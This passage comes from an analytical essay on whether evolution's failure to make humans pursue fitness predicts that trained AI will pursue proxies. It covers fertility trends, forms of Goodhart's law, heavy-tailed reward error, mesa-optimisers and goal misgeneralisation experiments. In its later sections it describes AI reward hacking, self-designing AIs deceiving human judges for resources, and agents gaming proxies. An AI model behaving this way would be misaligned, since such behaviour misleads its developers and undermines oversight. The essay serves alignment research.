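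Other commenters objected that Cannell was using the wrong measure. Within a species, selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whether the population grows or shrinks. Like selfishness in Gardner's example, such a gene can spread while it lowers everyone's reproduction, even if the species eventually dies out. Cannell answered that selection also acts on larger groups, which tends to produce defences against such genes, and that humans do well by any sensible measure. The critics seem right that selection within a species has more effect than selection between groups. By their measure, a person who could raise five children but stops at one gives up a share of the next generation, however large the population is.

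The population grew largely because fewer people died while births continued at nearly the old rate. In Great Britain the death rate began to fall in 1793, about ninety years before the birth rate, and most other countries went through the same sequence. This growth is good evidence that the drives to eat, avoid danger and protect children still worked, with a great deal of help from medicine and farming. It is weaker evidence about whether people would go on having children once they could easily avoid it.

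World population growth peaked at over 2% a year in the early 1960s and is now below 1%. The UN's 2024 projection has the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak in 2056, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. *Long-term population projections* (2024) calculates that if fertility never returns to replacement, the period with more than two billion people alive will have lasted only about 400 years. Cannell says humans will become the most successful species ever only "if current trends continue". Births have not been trending in that direction, and later technology could change the result again, for better or worse.

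### Would people trade their pleasures for more copies of their genes?

Soares's side of the dispute also relies on thought experiments. Suppose someone offers to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that serves all the same useful purposes, such as leading the person to settle in safe places with plenty of food. The mechanism accounts for long-term consequences better than the enjoyment did. If losing the enjoyment would put off potential partners, the offer includes an adjustment that exactly offsets that effect. Anyone who cared only about fitness should accept, but most people presumably would not.

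Most people would be horrified by an offer to kill them and replace them with something built from the same atoms that did nothing except spread their genes, as effectively as those atoms could. To a pure maximiser of fitness, this would be close to the best offer imaginable.

Both examples have confounds. Someone who refuses to let a stranger alter their brain may not believe the promises, and such distrust probably helped our ancestors. The second offer involves dying, so a refusal might show only that the fear of death is very strong. A parent who would die to save three children, but not to produce three hundred unknown descendants, shows more clearly that the number of gene copies isn't what the parent cares about.

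The best of the thought experiments separates love for one's children from concern for their genes, which nearly always go together in ordinary life. Suppose people's children could move their minds into computers and live happily without any DNA. Their parents might worry about whether it was safe, or whether the minds in the computers were really their children, but few would say that almost everything valuable about their children had been lost with their genomes. Sperm banks provide a milder, real-life example. A man can have several extra children by donating, which requires some tests and appointments, but most men never look into it.

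A defender of Cannell's view can accept all of this. People can refuse these offers and still have drives that served fitness very well in the past. If a small change to human psychology would obviously have produced many more descendants, selection would probably have found it. A squirrel would refuse the offers too, if it could understand them. The thought experiments are good evidence that people don't want copies of their genes for their own sake, but they don't show how many descendants people will leave, or whether people want children for other reasons, as many plainly do.

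### Selection on reproduction today

Selection on human reproduction hasn't stopped. Goodman and colleagues note that people who start having children earlier have more of them, which is one of the most consistent findings in both traditional and modern societies.

Milot and colleagues (2011) found signs of a genetic response to selection for earlier childbearing on Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec with detailed church records. Over 140 years, the average age at which women had their first child fell from about 26 to 22. By comparing relatives, the researchers estimated that much of this change was genetic, and that chance alone was unlikely to produce a genetic change that large. Better food or changing marriage customs could also have lowered the age, and it is difficult to separate their effects from those of genes using family records. The islanders lived before modern contraception,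 so the result shows how fast selection can act on the timing of births, but not what it favours now.

Genomic studies cover more recent generations. Kong and colleagues (2017) used a score that adds up genetic variants associated with more education. Icelanders with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, and among people born between 1910 and 1990 the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, or about 0.03 per generation. Such scores predict education only roughly, and a variant's effect on family size may depend on the society its carriers live in.

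Having children early doesn't always help a family line, either. If each generation is only 0.8 times as large as the one before, a line with 25 years between generations shrinks to 26% of its original size after 150 years, while a line with 30 years between generations shrinks to 33%, because the first has gone through six generations and the second only five. Goodman and colleagues point out that in populations below replacement, starting early helps only if it also leads to more children in total.

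### Could selection restore the wish for children?

If a stronger wish for children is partly inherited, people who have it should become more common. Suppose a fifth of the variation in this wish is genetic, and people one standard deviation above average in it have 0.3 more children than the average person. In a country with 1.6 children per woman, the breeder's equation then gives

0.2 × 0.3 / 1.6 ≈ 0.04

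standard deviations of change in the first generation. That adds only about 0.01 children per woman. Reaching 2.1 would take around fifty generations, or 1,500 years. The result is very sensitive to the invented numbers, however. With twice the genetic share and twice the effect on family size, it would take six or seven generations, or about 200 years.

Social change is much faster than either. Alberga (2026), in *StatCan says fertility rate remains at the all-time low seen the previous year*, reports that the average age of Canadian women giving birth rose from 26.7 in 1976 to 31.9 in 2025. This average covers all births, not just first ones, but the change was larger than the one on Île aux Coudres, went in the opposite direction and took about a third of the time.

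| Change | Years | Generations of 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Selection raises fertility from 1.6 to 2.1 (first example) | about 1,500 | about 50 |
| Selection raises fertility from 1.6 to 2.1 (second example) | about 200 | 6 to 7 |
| Age at first birth falls by 4 years, Île aux Coudres | 140 | 4.7 |
| Brazil goes from high to low birth rates | 54 | 1.8 |
| Average age of Canadian mothers rises by 5.2 years | 49 | 1.6 |
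| Sweden's fertility rate falls from 1.97 to 1.43 | 13 | 0.4 |

Selection also requires the same traits to be associated with large families for many generations, which is doubtful when the reasons for having children change within a single generation.

Some people expect a faster recovery because groups with large families, such as the Amish, pass on their way of life as well as their genes. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that this need not happen. Count only daughters, so that replacement is 1. If nobody joins a high-fertility group from outside, it grows only when

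(share of daughters who keep the group's habits) × (daughters per woman) > 1.

If women in the group have 1.2 daughters each and 80% of those daughters keep the group's habits, each woman is replaced by only 0.96 daughters who keep them, so the group shrinks even though its fertility is above replacement. Arenberg and colleagues also consider a case where low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each and a quarter of those daughters join the group. The population as a whole still shrinks, by a little over 1% per generation.

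High-fertility groups are also having fewer children than they used to. Arenberg and colleagues compared women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly developing countries, and the number of children they had by age 30 fell in all but two. In India, it fell in all sixteen groups they defined by region, religion, education, and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious women still have more children than non-religious women, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer than those born in the 1940s. A group that keeps nearly all its children and keeps having large families could still come to dominate a population, so a recovery in birth rates is possible but not guaranteed.

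If selection did raise birth rates, it would favour any inherited trait that led to more births, not necessarily a wish for children. Such traits include impatience to start a family, a temperament suited to strict religious communities, carelessness with contraceptives and, probably, a stronger love of babies. But parents with that stronger love would want babies, not the spread of their genes, and would presumably be no more upset than today's parents if their children gave up their genomes.

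## When an optimiser that works through correlations loses its target

Other processes besides natural selection also keep whatever scores well. Universities admit students by exam results, breeders choose which dogs to mate, and engineers train AI systems by keeping the changes that raise a score. The general argument is that such a process may produce something that pursues a proxy for the selection criterion, and that the proxy may later diverge from the criterion. This depends on four conditions: several inner goals are consistent with the past results of selection, a proxy is easier to find than the criterion, later options differ from those present during selection, and correction is slower than the pursuit of the proxy. People often state the argument without these conditions, as if it held for every optimiser.

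### When each condition fails

Suppose our ancestors had often come across sweet things with no energy in them, like today's diet drinks. Those who simply liked sweetness would have had fewer offspring, and selection would have favoured an appetite that also responded to energy. So fewer inner goals fit a record that includes cases where proxy and criterion disagree, but the record rules out only goals that depart from the criterion in the kinds of cases it contains.

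For animals that could taste sugar but had no concept of descendants, a proxy was easier to find than fitness. The proxy had no such advantage in the simulation by Abrantes and colleagues, where the program gave each agent a count of its genes and the agents learned to increase it. If a proxy and fitness are equally easy to find, selection favours neither, and the outcome depends on side effects, as it did with the planners and the people who liked fruit.

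A drive keeps working as well as it did before if later options stay within the range that shaped it. But an option can effectively fall outside that range because it was too rare to influence selection. For example, if one fruit in a million is extremely sweet and poisonous, someone who picks the sweetest of three fruits will almost never encounter one, but someone who can search ten million fruits for the sweetest probably will, even though the world hasn't changed.

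A proxy can still mislead when correction is fast, but it does less damage. In Metoyer's experiment with the reset button, a small penalty for pressing it was enough to make the agents solve the task again. Natural selection corrects human drives far more slowly.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of AI models that carried "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value. Models with better scores left more copies. The final average value was about −0.03 when scores and values were uncorrelated, and 0.40 when they were perfectly correlated. The strength of selection for high scores had little effect on where the population ended up. In another version, 10% of the available beliefs came from a cluster that scored well but did harm. About 32% of the beliefs in the final population were harmful and high-scoring,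 though the two figures aren't quite comparable because some beliefs from other clusters also count as harmful and high-scoring. Such beliefs became significantly rarer, without a loss in test scores, only when evaluators improved, the tests kept changing and mutation supplied new beliefs.

Even when all four conditions hold, drift is likely but not certain, because it also requires new options that the proxy and the criterion rank differently. Most human drives evolved before farming, yet appetite still served farmers well enough for the population to grow enormously.

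### What is wanted, what is measured and what is pursued

A breeder who wants healthy dogs but selects them by the prizes they win at shows is measuring something other than what she wants. Her measure also differs from what the selected dogs pursue, which is food and company.

AI developers have both problems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that developers can't train directly on what they want, so they use a proxy built from human ratings, AI ratings or automatic checks. The proxy is misspecified if it ranks outputs differently than the developers' real aim would. Even with a perfect measure, training might produce a system that pursues something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls the first problem outer alignment and the second inner alignment.

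Evolution illustrates only the inner problem. Differences in reproduction are natural selection's criterion itself, not a possibly mistaken measure of some intended goal. Human drives diverged from that criterion anyway. This is evidence that a mind selected by a correct criterion can still fail to adopt it, but not that people will choose the wrong criterion for their machines.

One gap can also offset another. A school might promote teachers for their pupils' exam results, while parents want their children to learn. A teacher who cares about the pupils and not the results may then serve the parents better than one who tries to raise the results.

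The same arithmetic applies to both gaps because in each, one quantity (the proxy) guides choices and another (the target) determines how good those choices are.

### A good correlation under selection

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even if a proxy has correlated with its target in the past, maximising the proxy may not maximise the target. The paper adds that this doesn't mean every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always hurts.

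The simplest case is reassuring. Suppose proxy and target are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and are related by a straight line plus bell-shaped noise, and that their correlation is 0.8. A candidate 3 standard deviations above average on the proxy will on average be

0.8 × 3 = 2.4

standard deviations above average on the target. That is 0.6 less than the proxy suggests, but still a large gain. The target also varies around 2.4 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so the chance that this candidate is below average on the target is about one in 30,000. At 6 standard deviations on the proxy, the expected target is 4.8. The shortfall has doubled, and so has the gain.

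Selecting by proxy can still raise the target when the two are only weakly correlated among the top candidates. In this example, the correlation within the top 1% by proxy is only 0.38, because those candidates have similar proxy values and differ mostly by noise. Yet their average target is 2.1 standard deviations above the population's. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call this pattern, in which the correlation fades to zero while the target keeps rising, benign. They prove that it occurs for normal distributions even when the error (the proxy minus the target) is correlated with the target, provided that the target varies more than the error does.

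### Rare, large errors

The result changes if the errors have a *heavy-tailed* distribution, meaning that the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than exponentially as the size of the error grows.

Suppose half of all candidates are good, with a target value of 1, and half are bad, with a target value of 0. The proxy is the target value plus an independent error. The error is at least 0.1, and the chance that it exceeds *x* is (0.1/*x*)³. Most errors are small, and the correlation between proxy and target is 0.985.

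| Keep only proxy values above | Share of candidates kept | Good candidates among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,800 | 89% |
| 5 | 1 in 85,000 | 66% |
| 10 | 1 in 840,000 | 58% |
| 100 | 1 in a billion | 51% |

Moderate selection works almost perfectly, but extreme selection is little better than tossing a coin. To pass a threshold of 10, a good candidate needs an error above 9 and a bad one needs an error above 10, and these are almost equally rare. If the errors had the same spread but became exponentially rarer with size, more than 99.99% of the candidates kept would be good at every threshold in the table.

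Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results for errors that are independent of the target. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the target, the average target among candidates above a threshold returns to the population average as the threshold rises. Extreme selection then ends up no better than no selection, which is a less alarming result than the paper's title suggests. If the error's tail is light enough and the target has no upper limit, the average target among those candidates rises without limit.

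El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the outcome can be much worse if the error depends on the target. They construct a case in which the errors average zero for every value of the target but have the heaviest tails where the target is worst. Raising the proxy then lowers the expected target without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi's paper on benign cases gives another example, in which low-target candidates tend to have the largest errors and the target falls to its minimum.

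Even when tails are light, selection on the proxy can stop improving the target if errors depend on the target. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the target is normally distributed, and only candidates within one standard deviation of average have any error, which is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy values then come almost entirely from these middling candidates when they have large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average target as 0, but it should be 1, because the best of these candidates need slightly smaller errors to reach a given proxy value. With either limit, the average target stops improving, whereas it would have kept rising if the errors were independent of the target.

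El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system that adjusts its suggestions to a user's replies. The proxy was the user's estimated satisfaction, calculated with an underestimate of how much past suggestions shape present tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the system, proxy and target had a correlation of 0.8, as in the reassuring example. The setting with the highest proxy value scored 986 on the target, while the best available score was 56,539. It's a toy model, but it shows that we can't tell from a correlation alone whether it's safe to pick the top candidate.

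### Chains of proxies

Many drives are linked to fitness only through several steps, as in Alexander's chain from reputation through power and wealth to the means to reproduce. Each step can correlate fairly strongly with the next even when the first does not correlate with the last.

If the correlation between *X* and *Y* is *a*, and between *Y* and *Z* is *b*, then the correlation between *X* and *Z* can be anything in the range

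*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

When both correlations are 0.7, this is 0.49 ± 0.51, so the third correlation can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) treats correlations as cosines of angles, which makes the range easier to picture. A correlation of 0.7 is an angle of about 45.6 degrees. Two such angles in opposite directions cancel out, giving a correlation of 1, while two in the same direction add up to about 91 degrees, just over a right angle, giving −0.02.

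With Alexander's three links at 0.7 each, the correlation between the two ends of the chain can be anywhere from −0.73 to 1, because the part of wealth that goes with power may not be the part that goes with having children. If the errors in the links are unrelated to one another, the correlations multiply, which gives 0.34. According to *When is correlation transitive*, two equal links guarantee a positive correlation only if each is above about 0.71, but correlation is transitive "on the average". So a long chain of proxies usually keeps some connection to the target, but the strength of the individual links doesn't guarantee it.

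### The four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Goodhart's law* now usually means that a measure tends to lose its link to the aim once people optimise the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

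In the *regressional* case, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average at basketball, but less exceptional at it than they are in height. The drop from 3 to 2.4 standard deviations is a regressional effect. It is unavoidable with an imperfect measure, but someone who knows the correlation can allow for it.

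In the extremal case, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the target doesn't hold. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who has learned to predict damage from its readings in ordinary storms will then underestimate the damage in a hurricane. Similarly, a taste for sweetness becomes a less reliable guide to nutrition in a shop full of food sweeter than any fruit.

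In the *causal* case, someone raises the proxy in a way that bypasses whatever linked it to the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so length correlates with quality, but rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better. Contraception is another example.

In the *adversarial* case, somebody with different aims exploits the measure. In a well-known story about colonial India, which may not be true, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

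A regressional effect by itself, with well-behaved errors, only makes the gain smaller. Extremal, causal and adversarial effects can turn the gain into a loss, and the original correlation doesn't help predict when they will. Most of the human examples are of these three kinds, so the formula for jointly normal variables is a poor guide to them.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

One remedy is to pursue the proxy while staying close to the behaviour under which it was a good guide. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies when this works. The paper defines a correlated proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions produced by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. It calls the proxy hackable if maximising it can yield a lower true reward than the base policy does.

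In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars influence motorway traffic. The aim is to reduce everyone's commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained on speed alone learned to block the slip roads, so motorway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the slip roads waited indefinitely. On the simulator's scale, the penalty for commuting time rose from about 2.3 under the base policy to 57. When training also penalised departures from the base policy, the best result was 1.15, not far from the 0.93 achieved by cars trained directly on commuting time.

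Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the true gain:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) · *D*) / *r*.

Here *r* is the correlation under the base policy, and both gains are measured in standard deviations under that policy. *D* is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new mix of situations and actions departs from the old one. With *r* = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.5 and *D* = 0.6, the true gain is at least (0.5 − 0.36)/0.8, or about 0.18. If the same proxy gain requires *D* = 1, the lower bound falls to −0.125, so there may be no true gain.

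The theorem assumes that the new policy leads only to situations and actions that the base policy also leads to. Otherwise *D* is infinite and the limit guarantees nothing. For human drives, the base policy is ancestral life, which didn't include supermarkets or contraceptives, so the theorem can't rule out harm from them. It doesn't predict harm either, because the result could still be good without a guarantee.

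A policy can miss its target badly even when each of its actions stays close to what the base policy would do. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy led over time to blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

The effect of limiting a policy's departure from the original also depends on how that departure is measured. Developers of language models commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which penalises rare extremes less than the chi-squared divergence does. Suppose the chance that an output's proxy reward exceeds *x* is 1/*x*². Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs. A policy that produces them once in a hundred raises the average reward by about 20, at a KL divergence of 0.08. A policy that instead produces rewards above 100,000 once in ten thousand outputs raises the average by about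 the same amount, at a divergence of only 0.0013. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no divergence. If the high reward comes from heavy-tailed error and the target is light-tailed, such policies can be no better than the original. They prove that these policies exist, not that training will find them. Capping the reward prevents the problem, and the two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed.

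### How much a fixed proxy would have to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a stronger claim about very capable agents that maximise a fixed proxy defined over outcomes. It proves that the proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about people's preferences for the result to be acceptable. This minimum grows as acceptable outcomes get rarer, and as any particular outcome gets less likely to be attainable. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to rank a great many of them correctly.

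In the simplest case Marklund and colleagues consider, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one in a million is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. The proxy then needs about 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes, which is large but feasible. They suggest that realistic cases would need millions or billions of terabytes, partly because a full description of a single outcome might take terabytes. But the length of that description doesn't enter their formula, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are.

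They also assume that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. A second theorem relaxes this, but only within groups of outcomes that all have the same value. People's preferences are more regular than that. Someone who learns that a person dislikes one kind of blackout can infer a lot about how that person feels about other kinds. The theorem supports the general worry about powerful optimisers with fixed goals, but the size of the problem depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

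The same paper has a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. If the best uninformed policies aren't all equally good in the actual environment, then for any amount of information, however small, optimising some proxy to some limited degree does better than the starting policy. So pursuing a proxy a little can be useful even when pursuing it without limit would be disastrous, as in the table of rare errors.

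*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) considers work with many aspects of quality and an evaluator that reports only a few numbers. If the evaluator reports a single score, the agent has only one number to improve, even if the evaluator is sophisticated. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises the main result: an agent optimising such a signal must put too little effort into the aspects the signal omits. How much harm this does depends on what those aspects are.

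### When good things rise together

Some people object that discussions of Goodhart's law make it look inevitable that a proxy will separate from its target, when good qualities often occur together. Arnold Schwarzenegger was a champion bodybuilder, then a film star, then governor of California. If one person in 80,000 reached the top of each field, independently of the others, only about one person in 500 trillion would reach the top of all three. But bodybuilding made him famous enough to get into films, and films made him famous enough to get into politics.

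People notice Schwarzenegger because he is unusual, and hardly anyone thinks that success in different fields is independent. Still, it is true that selecting for one good trait tends to bring others with it, even if nobody measures them separately. Suppose the traits are jointly normal, and an underlying quality gives several of them a correlation of 0.6 with the one a selector measures. Candidates 3 standard deviations above the mean on the measured trait will then average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on each of the others.

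Heavy tails can even help. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the target and the error both follow power laws and the target has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1. Book sales may be an example. A few books sell thousands of times as many copies as most others, so a book with an extraordinary first month is very likely to be a real bestseller rather than an average book with a lucky month.

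For much of history, the things people wanted formed a bundle of this sort with fitness, which is why Cannell could point to the human population as a success. Traits stay together only while they share a common cause or one keeps leading to the next. Contraception later broke one of those links, and family size dropped out of the bundle. A bundle can also contain bad traits, so an employer who selects for confidence may get arrogance along with competence.

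### A criterion checked on every output

A formal proof is written so that a computer program can check whether every step follows from the rules. If the checker has no bugs, it never accepts an invalid proof. Searching through a billion candidates is then as safe as searching through ten, because there is no error, heavy-tailed or otherwise, for the search to select. If a proof-writing system has acquired a bias toward short formulas or familiar lemmas, the bias may slow it down, but the checker will reject any invalid proof that results before anyone relies on it.

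If mathematicians skimmed each proof and rated how convincing it seemed, their ratings would at first be a good proxy for validity. But a system that tried enough proofs might find some that are wrong in ways the mathematicians tend to miss.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, applies a similar contrast to AI systems that design their own successors while people decide which ones get computing resources. If deceiving human judges adds to the share a system gets for its real ability, selection favours both deception and ability. Harris suggests that allocating resources by an objective test, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, could reduce this risk. But the test might still measure the wrong thing. Harris also finds that if the criterion is only correlated with human benefit, and there is no limit to how bad outcomes can get,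 the result can be catastrophic even when the criterion is maximised.

Checking formal proofs has the same limitation. The checker establishes that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is interesting or that its formal statement matches the intended question. It also provides no evidence about what the system would do in work that nobody can check this way.

Natural selection's criterion, the number of offspring, is also exact. But it applies only after a life is over, and to everything the person did in that life taken together, so selection can't reject a single dessert or a single use of contraception the way a checker rejects a faulty proof. An exact criterion can prevent drift only if it applies to each output before the output has any effect and covers what people care about.

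Whether a proxy drifts from its criterion therefore depends on whether past selection ever acted on cases where the two differed, how the proxy's errors behave across the options now available, and whether correction comes before the damage. All three conditions were unfavourable for human drives once contraception became common.

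## Whether the argument carries over to trained AI systems

Developers build modern AI systems by training neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. They score a network's outputs, and a procedure called *gradient descent* changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. After many repetitions, the network scores well. Like natural selection, gradient descent responds only to results under past conditions. The finished network might therefore pursue the score, the aim its developers had in mind, or a proxy for either.

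### Brains as learned optimisers

The usual comparison with evolution comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They call gradient descent the *base optimiser* and the score it uses the *base objective*. Sometimes training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, which searches through possible actions or plans and picks those that do best by an objective stored inside it. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below", and its internal objective the *mesa-objective*. In the case of evolution, natural selection is the base optimiser, fitness is the base objective, and human brains are mesa-optimisers with objectives of their own.

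Many products of selection aren't optimisers in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for something that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. Plants mostly respond in fixed ways. A trained network could resemble a plant or a brain in this respect, depending on its internal workings, so good behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison between natural selection and AI training "an evocative analogy" and, "to some extent, an existence proof", but they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. Natural selection selected minds only by their results and still produced minds with other goals. This shows that such an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens or whether gradient descent is prone to it.

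Yudkowsky and Soares conclude much more from it. In a 2022 list of dangers, quoted in the essay *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Yudkowsky argues that training hard on an exact criterion doesn't create a mind that pursues it, and that this is "what happened in the only case we know about". He also expects a system's abilities to survive a change of conditions better than its goals do. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it has no reason to correct a wrong goal that happens to give good results during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) offers some formal support for this asymmetry. It cites Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent robustly capable in an environment must have learned how that environment works. The theorem takes the agent's goal as given, so it puts no similar limit on what the goal can be.

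*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) applies the argument to AI far more capable than people. Its online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, compares developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer, because training strengthens whatever inner mechanisms most easily produce better outputs, as selection did with squirrels. The book argues that a very capable AI would end up with a messy set of drives formed this way, and that human extinction would be a side effect of its pursuing them. That conclusion requires more than showing that drives can diverge from the training target. Divergence would have to be normal and large, and developers would have to fail to correct it in time.

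### Selection on genomes and training of whole networks

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that natural selection and gradient descent work on different things. Natural selection changes genomes, which set up the brain's reward circuits and ways of learning, and a person's values then form through experience. Gradient descent directly changes the network that does the thinking. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates before selection takes its next step, and most of that learning is lost when the person dies. He thinks no sane developer would use computing power this way or leave such a learner unsupervised, so he considers evolution a poor source of lessons for AI development.

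Pope prefers to compare AI training with learning during a single human life. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees in a 2025 review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, and sets out a different mapping.

| Human case | Counterpart for Hubinger and colleagues | Counterpart for Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers' search for good settings, if they run one |
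| Genome | Not treated separately | The code for training and running the agent |
| Learning during life | Not treated separately | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained network | The trained network |

On Byrnes's mapping, hunger corresponds to part of the reward function, which developers write themselves.

Pope adds that no one learned in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. Each person learns from scratch in the world they are born into, so ancestral and modern people are like two training runs on different data. If so, the differences between them don't show what a trained system does when its environment changes.

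The objection seems right about learned values, such as a love of a particular kind of music, but it is weaker for inherited drives. The liking for sweetness spread under one set of conditions and now operates under another, whatever else each person learns. Gradient descent has finer control than natural selection, but that control is over behaviour in training and does not settle what the network does elsewhere.

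Experiments on small agents support this, since they involve gradient descent with no genome in between. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. introduced the term *goal misgeneralisation* in 2022, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). It refers to cases where an agent stays capable in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the classic case, in which agents were trained on a video game called CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

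Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem more systematically. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. An agent trained for three million steps to find a red cross had no evidence about whether the colour or the shape mattered. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal and 96 on one goal followed by another. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that no agent had seen.

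The agents had fairly consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score, so that the chance of an agent choosing one object over another depended on the difference between their scores. A difference of 1 means the agent has about a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scoring object. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the rest. Shape usually mattered more than colour.

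These are tiny networks in toy mazes, but they were trained on an exact criterion, had no genome, and still acquired definite preferences that the criterion did not determine. So goals can diverge without the two-level process that Pope describes. That process may well help explain why human goals diverged so far, which is a good reason not to expect a gap of the same size in AI.

Critics of Pope also doubt that developers avoid the two-level arrangement altogether. A model that reasons at length about a hard problem carries out its own long search within one round of training. But it doesn't permanently change its parameters while it reasons, so this search only partly resembles a lifetime of learning.

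### How much more feedback helps

Natural selection acts on roughly one number per life, which comes decades after most of the choices that affected it, while the maze agents got a score at every step. Extra feedback makes behaviour in training more reliable, but more cases of the same kind can't rule out a wrong goal. For example, another billion mazes containing a single red cross would give an agent no feedback on how to treat red rings.

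*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes the same point about labels that are always correct. Suppose engineers train a model to classify code as safe or unsafe, using only code they can fully check. A model that correctly identifies safe code and a model that predicts what the engineers would say get identical scores in training, but they give different answers on code written to fool the engineers.

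Developers can, however, search for cases where two goals call for different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this with *regret*, the gap between the best achievable score and the score the agent gets. Here are some invented values for a game like CoinRun, played by an agent that always runs right.

| Level | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
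| Coin at the right-hand end | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin somewhere else | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the coin is somewhere else in only one level in a thousand, the agent loses an average of 0.001 points per level by ignoring the coin, and ordinary training puts very little pressure on it to change. A method that picks levels by regret picks exactly the levels where the coin is somewhere else. Picking levels by low scores would work less well, because it would be just as likely to pick levels where no agent could score well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports that training on high-regret situations reduces goal misgeneralisation.

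Developers can use software to search for informative cases, which natural selection cannot do. This advantage is limited to the situations that their software can generate.

### A criterion that stays the same

People who deny that fitness was ever a target often find the denial reassuring, because the traits favoured in nature kept changing, whereas developers can hold a criterion fixed throughout training. On Byrnes's reading of an essay by Kaj Sotala, Sotala would say that selection worked, because people still have the drives it gave them. By the same reasoning, a system that developers consistently trained to be helpful should stay helpful.

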